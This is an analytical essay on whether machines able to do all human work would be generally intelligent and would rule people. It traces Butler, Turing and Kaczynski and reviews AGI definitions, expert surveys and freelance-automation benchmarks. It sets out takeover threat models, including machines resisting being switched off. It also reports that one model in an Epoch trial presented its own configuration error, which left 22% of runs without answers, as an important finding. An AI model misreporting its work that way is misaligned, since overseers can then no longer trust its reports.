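# Whether machines that can do all human work would be generally intelligent, and whether they would rule people

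## The argument and the terms it uses

Machines have taken over one kind of human work after another since the Industrial Revolution, and for more than 160 years writers have asked what would happen if they took over all of it. One old argument holds that such machines would be generally intelligent, as people are, that they would therefore have minds, and that they would eventually rule people. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute each of these steps. They also use some central terms, especially "strong AI", in more than one sense, so people who disagree about the argument may be disputing different claims.

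A short version of the argument appeared in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, quoted at length a passage that had troubled him since he first read it. Its author supposes that computer scientists succeed in building intelligent machines that can do all things better than human beings can. Large organised systems of machines would then presumably do all the work, and people would either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

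If the machines make the decisions, the author thinks it impossible to guess how they would behave, except that the human race would be at their mercy. He expects people to drift into this position, rather than knowingly hand over all power or have machines seize it. As society grows more complicated and machines more capable, people let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for any human being to make intelligently. By then people cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

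The author thinks that if people keep control, only a tiny elite will have it. The average person might still run a private car or computer, but the elite would control the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill the rest. A humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one might look after them, with wholesome hobbies for all and "treatment" for the dissatisfied. He writes that people looked after in this way might be happy but would not be free, and he compares them to domestic animals.

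Joy had found the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that doesn't name the passage's author until the next page. The author was Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, he killed three people and wounded 23 between 1978 and 1995 with bombs he mailed to scientists and leaders in the technology industries. The passage comes from the 35,000-word manifesto that he sent to The New York Times and The Washington Post in 1995, with a threat to kill more people. Joy notes that the two newspapers published it jointly and under duress. One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. He admitted with evident discomfort that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage, and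 whether that reasoning is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Joy also describes how he got the book. In the autumn of 1998, after a conference, he was in a hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument with Searle from a panel earlier that day. Kurzweil held that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this could not happen because the robots could not be conscious.

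That is a reasonable response to Kurzweil, because anyone who hopes to live on as a robot has good reason to care whether the robot will experience anything. It is much less clear that it answers Kaczynski, since nobody in his passage becomes a robot and nothing in it depends on what the machines feel. Joy does not separate sentience from intelligence. In telling the story, he moves from "sentient robots" to "intelligent robots" within a few sentences, as though a forecast of one were a forecast of the other.

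### Butler and Turing

The English writer Samuel Butler imagined machine rule long before there were computers. The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among animals. He argued that people were themselves building the creature that would succeed man as master of the earth. Year by year, they were giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to the machines "what intellect has been to the human race". Butler predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

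Butler claimed to welcome this prospect. He argued that the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and mend them, and that people would probably live better domesticated than wild. Then he called for the destruction of every machine, adding that anyone who called this impossible would be proving that human servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how seriously he meant any of this, since he also pictured people longing for "a fertile union between two steam engines". John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man* traces the idea from the letter to the chapter "Book of the Machines" in Butler's later novel *Erewhon* (1872).

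The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, he said, people should expect the machines to take control in the way that Butler describes in his novel *Erewhon*. In another warning from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing suggested that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Kaczynski argues that people would by then depend on the machines too much to turn them off.

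### The six steps

Together, these writings suggest the six-step argument below, though none of the writers set it out in this form.

1. Machines will be able to do all human work, that is, every task or occupation for which people are paid, better and more cheaply than people do it.
2. Whatever can do all human work is generally intelligent.
3. A generally intelligent machine has a mind.
4. Such machines would seek power, or people would give it to them.
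5. So the machines would rule people. They would make decisions that bind a population, and the population could not in practice refuse, reverse or replace those decisions.
6. Their rule would be bad.

The steps need different kinds of support. The claim that machines will do all human work is a forecast, and evidence about what machines can do is directly relevant to it. Whether doing all that work requires general intelligence depends partly on the facts and partly on how the term is defined. The claim that anything generally intelligent has a mind belongs to the philosophy of mind, and counting automated jobs will not establish it. Step 4 combines a prediction about machines with a prediction about people, and either could be true without the other.

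Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone, because a machine that seeks power may fail to get it, and people who give power away can sometimes take it back. The argument also needs a reason why nobody would stop the machines from gaining power or remove them afterwards.

The last step is a judgement of value, so two people could agree on every prediction in the list and still disagree about it. Butler and Kaczynski both compare people in the future to domestic animals. Butler writes that they will be comfortable. Kaczynski grants that they may be happy but still considers this a catastrophe, because they will have lost their freedom.

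### The mind route and the dependence route

Kaczynski argues from machines that do all the work to machines in effective control without claiming that such machines are generally intelligent (step 2) or have minds (step 3). He postulates his starting point and gives no evidence for it. The work is then done by "vast, highly organized systems of machines", and such a system could consist of thousands of special-purpose devices, none able to do another's job. He calls the machines intelligent, but his argument relies only on their decisions bringing better results than human ones. He attributes no wishes or experiences to them. He keeps only a weakened version of the second half of step 4, in which people give power away a little at a time, and each transfer is sensible when they make it.

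Kaczynski had introduced this idea earlier in the manifesto with the example of the car, which appears in the excerpts on a University of Washington course page. In his account, nobody had to own a car at first, and people who preferred to walk lost nothing. Then cities changed shape around the car, until most people no longer lived within walking distance of their jobs and shops and had to drive or take public transport. Kaczynski thought that whole societies come to depend on their inventions in the same way, and he asked readers to imagine the system of the 1990s without its computers.

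Kaczynski's car example shows that people can get locked into a technology they adopted freely. But a town that cannot function without cars can still set speed limits, tax fuel and close streets. For dependence to turn into rule, the machines must also make the decisions, and people must have lost the ability to make those decisions themselves or to hand them to something else. Kaczynski asserts that this will happen once the problems become complex enough, but the car example doesn't support that claim.

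The argument has two versions. In the first, the mind route, machines rule because they have minds and ends of their own. This version needs all of the first five steps. In the second, the dependence route, people come to rely on machine decisions until they cannot withdraw, whether or not the machines have minds. If Searle's remark to Kurzweil is right, the mind route fails, but the dependence route could still hold because it does not require machines to be conscious. Searle made a similar objection in 2014 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about intelligent machines.

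The two routes give different reasons why people might not switch a machine off. On the mind route, the worry is that the machine would stop them. On the dependence route, the switch works, but nobody dares to use it because the hospitals, the food supply and the payments all run through the machine. Evidence about one worry may be of little use for the other. If machines turned out to have no aims of their own, people could worry less about resistance, but they still wouldn't know whether a country could run its own affairs after a month without the machines.

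Some of the bad outcomes in these writings don't involve machines ruling people, so objections to the idea of machine rule don't address them. In Kaczynski's second case, the machines obey and a small group of people rules through them. Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, which died out when better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support the human population. Kaczynski also considered what would happen if the computer scientists failed. He argued that machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of workers whom nobody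 wants to employ.

### Four terms, one of them with two meanings

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a set of course notes from Aalto University, applies the term "narrow AI" to systems built for particular tasks or bounded domains, such as playing chess, recognising faces or filtering spam. A chess program may beat human players but be unable to recognise a face.

General intelligence is the ability to perform, and to learn to perform, a wide and open-ended range of tasks. A machine with this ability is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Writers disagree about where the threshold lies, and the Aalto notes distinguish how many kinds of task a system can handle from how reliably it does each of them. The definition concerns only ability and leaves open whether the machine has any inner life.

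Superintelligence means intelligence far above the best human level in nearly every field. Wilks traces the idea at least to the "ultraintelligent machine" that I. J. Good described in 1965, and he quotes Bostrom's definition, which requires a large advantage over the best human minds in many very general domains. Wilks explains that the word "many" matters because computers have long outdone people in single fields such as arithmetic and chess. Doing all human work is a lower bar. A set of machines could do every job somewhat better and more cheaply than the people now employed in it, and still be no match for the best human scientist or general. The gap between the two standards matters more on the mind route, where a machine that wanted power might have to outwit determined human opposition, than on the dependence route, where the machines' decisions need only be good enough for people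 to prefer them.

The first problem is the term "strong AI", which Searle (1980) introduced in *Minds, brains, and programs* for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, with understanding and other mental states. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, to which he had no objection. Neither term refers to how many tasks a machine can do. Searle thought that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think, but he denied that running a program is ever enough by itself. Joy's report of what he said in the bar, "Robots couldn't be conscious", is blunter than anything in that argument.

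Later writers broadened both terms. In Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI, the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* uses "weak AI" for the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and "strong AI" for the hypothesis that machines that do so are really thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* makes much the same distinction. In looser use, as Aalto University notes, "weak" has come to mean narrow and "strong" general. So a machine that did every human job without understanding anything would be weak AI in the textbook's sense but strong AI in the looser one.

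IBM's *What is strong AI?* shows how easily two meanings of "strong AI" can be confused. It describes strong AI as general intelligence, saying that it has to perform a variety of tasks equally well, and describes a test that compares a machine's textual, visual and auditory output with a human's. It then turns to the question of whether a machine can have a mind, using Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules and understands none of it. Even if Searle's argument is sound, it does not show that machines can't do many tasks as well as people do. In his example the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he grants the performance and disputes only the understanding. A reader who misses the change of meaning can easily take his argument against strong AI as proof that no machine will ever do many tasks as well as people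 do.

The same confusion also works in the other direction, where it lets people reach step 3 without an argument. Someone might call a machine that can do every job "strong AI", meaning only that its abilities are general. Someone else might then conclude that the machine has a mind, because Searle defined strong AI that way, and soon that it has ends of its own. Neither has given a reason to think that a machine with those abilities would have a mind. From here on, this report uses "strong AI" only in Searle's sense and "general intelligence" for the breadth of what a machine can do.

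## What it means for machines to do all human work, and how much they do now

The argument starts from the forecast that machines will soon do all human work, but the people who make this forecast hold machines to quite different standards. Some count every job, and others count only desk jobs. Some require the machines to be cheaper than people, while others would accept a machine that did the work at several times the price. Machines could meet one of these standards decades before another, so the forecast means little until the speaker says which standard applies.

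### Five definitions

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. Machines would pass it by doing the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. The test counts whole jobs and includes physical ones, since people ordinarily drive trucks and clean houses. It sets no limit on cost. Machines would only have to do the work acceptably, not better than the people now employed.

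OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This standard is weaker than step 1, because machines could meet it while people still did a large minority of the paid work. The charter also doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by jobs, hours or wages. These measures could give different answers, and by at least one of them a system with no body might qualify by doing desk work alone.

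AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses two stricter definitions in its surveys of AI researchers, including *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include physical work. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both, so a job counts as automatable even if every employer still hires people for it.

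Respondents also had to ignore any aspect of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a member of a jury. This exception probably covers priests and athletes too. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still follow human tournaments because they want to watch people play, however good the programs get. The exception is sensible, but it is hard to say what it covers, because some patients want a human nurse for much the same reason. A juror makes a binding decision about someone else, and a society might well insist on human judges and legislators for the same reason that it insists on human jurors. Machines could then reach FAOL, as the surveys define it, while people still held every office with the power to bind others.

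The fifth definition excludes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked its panel about a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better tools.

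This definition sets a high standard for quality but a low one for nearly everything else. In an occupation with 20 such tasks, the system could fail two and still qualify, so an employer might need a person in every office to do those two. The system could also qualify while costing five times as much as a worker, and many employers would have no reason to buy it at that price.

| Definition | What machines must do | Physical work | Cost | Adoption | Jobs where being human is the point |
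|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs people ordinarily do, acceptably | Included | No limit | Not required | No exception |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work, better than people | Not excluded | No limit | Not required | No exception, though "most" leaves room for them |
| HLMI | Every task, better than people | Included | Cheaper than people | Not required | Human advantage ignored |
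| FAOL | Every occupation, better than people | Included | Cheaper than people | Not required | Human advantage ignored |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, better than a top-tenth professional | Excluded | Up to five times human labour | On sale, but not necessarily in use | No exception |

None of the five definitions requires that people have handed work over to machines, so someone could accept step 1 under any of them and still expect people to be doing most of the work.

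### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has asked about HLMI and FAOL in four rounds. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gathered answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues for AI research. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two of those venues. Each person who answered a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, which is a smooth curve that gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by any given year, and averaged the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches one half. It isn't a date that most respondents chose, and individual forecasts varied enormously.

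Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published their answers in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

| Survey round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
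| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, during which ChatGPT was released. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. Respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

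These dates are uncertain, partly because they depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the years, while the other half received fixed years and gave the probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

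The sample is also limited. About one in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 responded. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. If these researchers expect faster progress than others do, the survey's dates are later than a representative sample would give. Every answer in the series also predates the systems of 2025 and 2026.

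Forecasts from a different panel provide a rough check. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI as defined above exists. The median answer was 80%. If that does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts would reach an even chance later than 2050, roughly between then and 2065. This range is approximate because it combines medians.

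This panel was asked only about desk work, yet it gave a later date than the AI researchers had given for all tasks, including physical ones. The institute's higher bar for quality may explain some of the gap. But the panels were also made up of different people, which may matter as much as any difference in the definitions.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

In every round of the surveys, respondents put FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI. This is strange because, if an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. The wording even gives some reason to expect FAOL first, since FAOL requires only that someone could build the machines.

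The participants were not contradicting themselves, because, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, some received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. In 2023 the first question received 1,714 answers and the second 774. It is still puzzling that two groups drawn from the same population differed so much.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. It may be a framing effect, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same event. Respondents may see a looser connection between tasks and occupations than the researchers do. Other differences between the questions may also be responsible. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when four occupations (truck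 driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen.

The last of these explanations looks the most promising. Someone who has just named the job they think is hardest to automate, and guessed that it won't be automatable until 2110, can hardly say a moment later that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. The assumption about disruption seems too weak to explain much of the gap, since respondents would have to think a collapse of science very likely for it to add 69 years. Asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions would directly test whether those questions affect the answers.

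Another explanation, which fails, is that an occupation is less likely to be automatable than any one of its tasks. Suppose that an occupation consists of 20 tasks and that each has an independent 0.95 probability of being automatable by some future date. The whole occupation is automatable only if all 20 tasks are, which has a probability of 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Someone thinking about any one task would say that machines will almost certainly be able to do it, while someone thinking about the occupation would say that they probably won't. Each task would need a probability of about 0.966 for the occupation to have an even chance of being automatable.

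The result depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks are independent. If the need for nimble hands were the only obstacle in all 20 tasks, machines that could do one could do them all, and the probability for the occupation would also be 0.95. Real occupations presumably lie between these cases.

This arithmetic explains why machines might do most tasks long before they could take over most occupations. It doesn't explain the gap in the surveys, because HLMI requires *every* task. Machines that can do every task can do all 20 in this occupation and all the tasks in every other one, so the two measures coincide. The arithmetic could explain the gap only if respondents misread "every task" as something like "almost any task". The 2042 date would then be a forecast of something weaker than both HLMI and step 1.

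News reports seldom mention any of this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the survey data and found that the HLMI figures had been reported far more widely than the FAOL ones. It merged the two sets of answers into a single estimate, which avoids choosing a headline figure selectively but averages over a disagreement that nobody has explained. Anyone who cites these surveys in support of step 1 should give both dates.

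### Whole projects

The most direct measurement of machines doing paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They asked AI agents (AI systems that can carry out long sequences of actions on a computer) to complete real freelance projects from start to finish. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a test built by the data company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how much freelance work AI agents can do. Scale AI collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and kept 240. Each project came with the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work that the professional had delivered. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the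 freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some were much larger, which raised the mean to 28.9 hours. Three human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

The Center for AI Safety's 2026 *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the freelance projects in the test, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Fable 5's rate was originally 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure was based on only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had assessed the other 22. If Fable 5 had failed all 22,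 its rate would still have been 14.6%.

The best rate therefore rose about sixfold in about eight months. Part of the rise came from better conditions for the agents, so it doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. At launch each agent had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newer models $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the money ran out. These conditions are realistic, and a client would care only about the result.

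The higher budgets also matter for definitions that require machines to be cheaper than people. Half of the projects cost the client $200 or less, so a run that used the full $150 would save little on many of them and would cost more than hiring a person for the cheapest. The automation rate does not reflect this, although Scale AI reports cost savings separately.

There are other reasons for caution. With 240 projects, chance in the selection alone makes a rate of 15.8% uncertain by nearly five percentage points in either direction. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the index in *Remote Labor Index* and gave the verdict "Not enough info", neither endorsing the test nor calling it flawed. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude physical labour, work that needs direct contact with a client, and work that takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's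 search ranking. The index doesn't measure some paid remote work, such as tutoring and customer service.

Still, the index tests something close to the claim in step 1, and the best published agent failed about five projects in six. Scale AI analysed the early agents' failures and found poor quality in 45.6% of cases and incomplete work, such as truncated videos and missing files, in 35.7%. In other cases the agents delivered corrupt files, or drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. They did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, report writing and finding data.

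### How high scores and failed projects fit together

The same models do far better on many other tests. Both kinds of result can be accurate, partly because the arithmetic of the 20 tasks also applies to the parts of a project. A client accepts a project only if every important part is right, while a benchmark often gives credit for each part.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked it against the standards they would apply to an employee. The trial covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision,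 if a person had submitted it.

The requirements these models met may have been the easy ones, so meeting two thirds of the total does not mean they were two thirds of the way to doing the jobs. The models could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments that anyone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs produced none. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An error like that matters more than its share of the marks suggests, because it makes the conclusion wrong however good the rest of the work is.

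The results on Epoch's tasks understate the models' abilities a little, because a test that drops each task once machines master it will always show machines failing at the rest. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional workflows whose results can be checked, reports both a partial-credit score and a pass rate. It has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. The leading entry, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% with partial credit but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. If the tasks it passed earned full marks, the ones it failed earned about 58% on average. A manager who saw only the partial-credit score would expect a competent worker, although more than half of the work might need to be redone.

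The choice of tasks also raises benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. In their trial, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or a feel for the house style. Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, even with many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from.

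Automated grading can inflate the scores further. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, where people had found 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.33%. The judge ranked the models correctly but more than doubled their scores. On one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect the geometry, which is the kind of work current agents are weakest at.

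Some of the highest figures for automation include tasks that people still do. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) began with 18,786 tasks from O*NET, a US database of what people do in their occupations, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge which of them a language model could speed up. GPT-4 picked out 62.6%. A task qualified if the model could save at least 10% of the worker's time, but a worker who saves a tenth of the time is still doing the task, so 62.6% is not the share of work that machines can do. The paper used the figure only to choose tasks for a survey of workers.

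### Longer tasks

If agents fail mainly because projects are long, better endurance might fix the problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures something close to endurance with its "80% time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the best value as of 20 April 2026 as 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's experts had expected about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2028.

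Progress on software was running ahead of the forecasts, but the pattern doesn't carry over to freelance work in general. The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a video game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly. A machine that could stay on task for a week might still be unable to do either. METR's horizon is therefore not a reliable guide to when machines will automate all remote work, let alone all work.

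### Physical work

Every measurement so far concerns work on a computer. HLMI and FAOL also require machines to lay bricks and repair pipes, and to do it more cheaply than people. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, but factory robots repeat a few movements in a place built around them, whereas a plumber works in a different house each day.

Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 predicted later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for machines to do the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for the work of AI researchers. The 2023 respondents still gave at least an even chance that machines would be able to fold laundry within ten years, but they expected wiring a house to take longer. Industry analysts may expect the same order. In *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Hinchcliffe describes a model of the labour market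 in which a shock to cognitive work comes before a wave of humanoid robots. This is a scenario and adds no evidence about what robots can do.

If robotics were delayed for a long time, machines would still need people to build and repair them, as Butler's did. This would give people leverage over the machines on the mind route. It would protect people much less on the dependence route, because making decisions is desk work, and people could leave it to machines while still doing the physical work themselves.

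### Use in practice

The surveys tell respondents to ignore adoption, but adoption matters for the dependence route because people become dependent only on machines they use. People can start using machines for a job before the machines do it better than people. Portfolio reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030. Assisting with an hour of work falls far short of both replacing the worker and meeting the standard in step 1.

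Clients on freelance marketplaces were buying less human work within months of ChatGPT's launch, when models were far weaker than those that now fail most of the Remote Labor Index. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* cites research in the journal *Management Science* showing that, within eight months of the launch, postings for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation had fallen 21% relative to less exposed ones.

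Some clients then hired people to repair the results. Listings on Freelancer.com for correcting AI-made work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Search Engine Journal describes an illustrator who turned down about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, which the client expected to take 15 minutes each. Another freelancer spent two or three hours on each card of a tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. The listings show that clients use machines for work the machines can't finish, but not how often AI-made work needs repair, since listings would also rise if more people used AI and the failure rate stayed the same.

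Demand is changing as well as shrinking in places. In *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI and Upwork report that clients are asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours of work. Both companies profit from this kind of work, so they have an interest in the finding, but it is consistent with the repair listings. When a machine does part of a project, a person often has more to do on the rest.

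Once a machine's part of a job no longer needs checking, an employer has little reason to keep paying a person to do it. As a small example, Epoch now partly automates the charting step that Hong and colleagues dropped from their test. This is a transfer of the kind Kaczynski described, though Epoch's staff can presumably still draw a chart and could take the work back.

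## Does doing all human work require general intelligence?

Step 2 of the argument is that whatever can do all human work is generally intelligent. Some writers make this true by definition. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) define artificial general intelligence as the ability of AI systems to perform all the tasks that humans can perform. On that definition, anyone who accepts step 1 must accept step 2, but step 2 adds nothing to step 1. General intelligence in the sense used so far includes the ability to *learn* an open-ended range of tasks, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. Machines could conceivably do every job that exists today without that ability, so step 2 needs an argument.

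### Why the work seems to demand it

It is hard to see how a machine could do all human work with only narrow intelligence. Employers pay people to learn jobs that didn't exist a few years ago, manage other people, find out things that nobody knows, and build machines. A site manager may spend a morning dealing with a late delivery of steel and a quarrel between two crews. Unlike a chess position, neither problem comes with a list of permitted moves.

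Building AI is the most important job to consider here. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can also automate AI research, since that consists of human tasks. The AI Impacts surveys likewise count AI research among the occupations to be automated. Machines that did all human work would therefore also build machines for whatever jobs remained.

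This argument can fail because varied work does not always require versatile workers. A country's workforce does every job in the country, although no citizen could do more than a few of them. Perhaps narrow machines could divide the work in the same way.

### A large set of specialised systems

Drexler worked out this possibility in detail under the name "comprehensive AI services". He defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. In his standard example, a translation system takes in a text, puts out a text and is then finished. It might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but it does not need to drive a car or improve itself. Complicated services use simpler ones. An aircraft design service, for example, might use one that simulates airflow. Drexler expects services to multiply until together they cover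 nearly every task.

Suppose specialised systems covered every paid task today and new tasks replaced 2% of all tasks each year. If nobody added new systems, the existing ones would cover 98% of tasks after one year, about 82% (0.98^10) after ten years, and about half after 34 years.

A fixed collection of narrow machines could do all human work only until the work changed, and then something would have to build the missing systems. If people built them, people would still have paid work, so machines wouldn't be doing all of it. If machines built them, the whole set would keep acquiring abilities that nobody gave it at the start, which would meet the definition of general intelligence.

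If people built the systems, they might not have much building to do. If they needed six months to produce a system for each new task, only about 1% of tasks would be waiting for one at any moment, and an economist might reasonably call that economy automated. It would still fall short of step 1, and the jobs left to people would be influential, since whoever builds the new systems has a large say in what those systems do.

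The 2% is an assumption, but we can roughly estimate the real rate from past changes in job titles. David Autor and colleagues (2024) found in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles didn't exist in 1940. If the other 40% is what remained after 78 years of steady replacement, the rate was about 1.2% a year. At that rate, a fixed set of systems would still cover about 89% of the work after a decade. Job titles are a poor measure of tasks, though, because a new title can cover old tasks, and a secretary today does little that a secretary did in 1940. This uncertainty doesn't affect the argument, which holds for any rate above zero.

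Korinek and Suh raise a better objection. They grant that innovation keeps producing new job tasks, but argue that these are only new combinations of unchanging "atomistic" tasks, which are far smaller than the tasks labour statisticians list. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding a student's question and reading students' expressions. They analyse prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, in the same way. A prompt engineer decides what output to aim for, writes a request, reads the result, judges it and decides whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI models existed. If Korinek and Suh are right, the coverage of machines that could do every atomistic task wouldn't decay, because no new atomistic tasks would appear.

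But someone or something still has to combine the pieces. A machine facing a new job must work out which old tasks it involves, put them in order and notice when the result is bad. Korinek and Suh count planning and keeping track of the plan among the small tasks that make up teaching. A set of machines that covered every atomistic task would therefore have these abilities, and could take on any new job that a person could. Their account removes the decay from the example and strengthens step 2.

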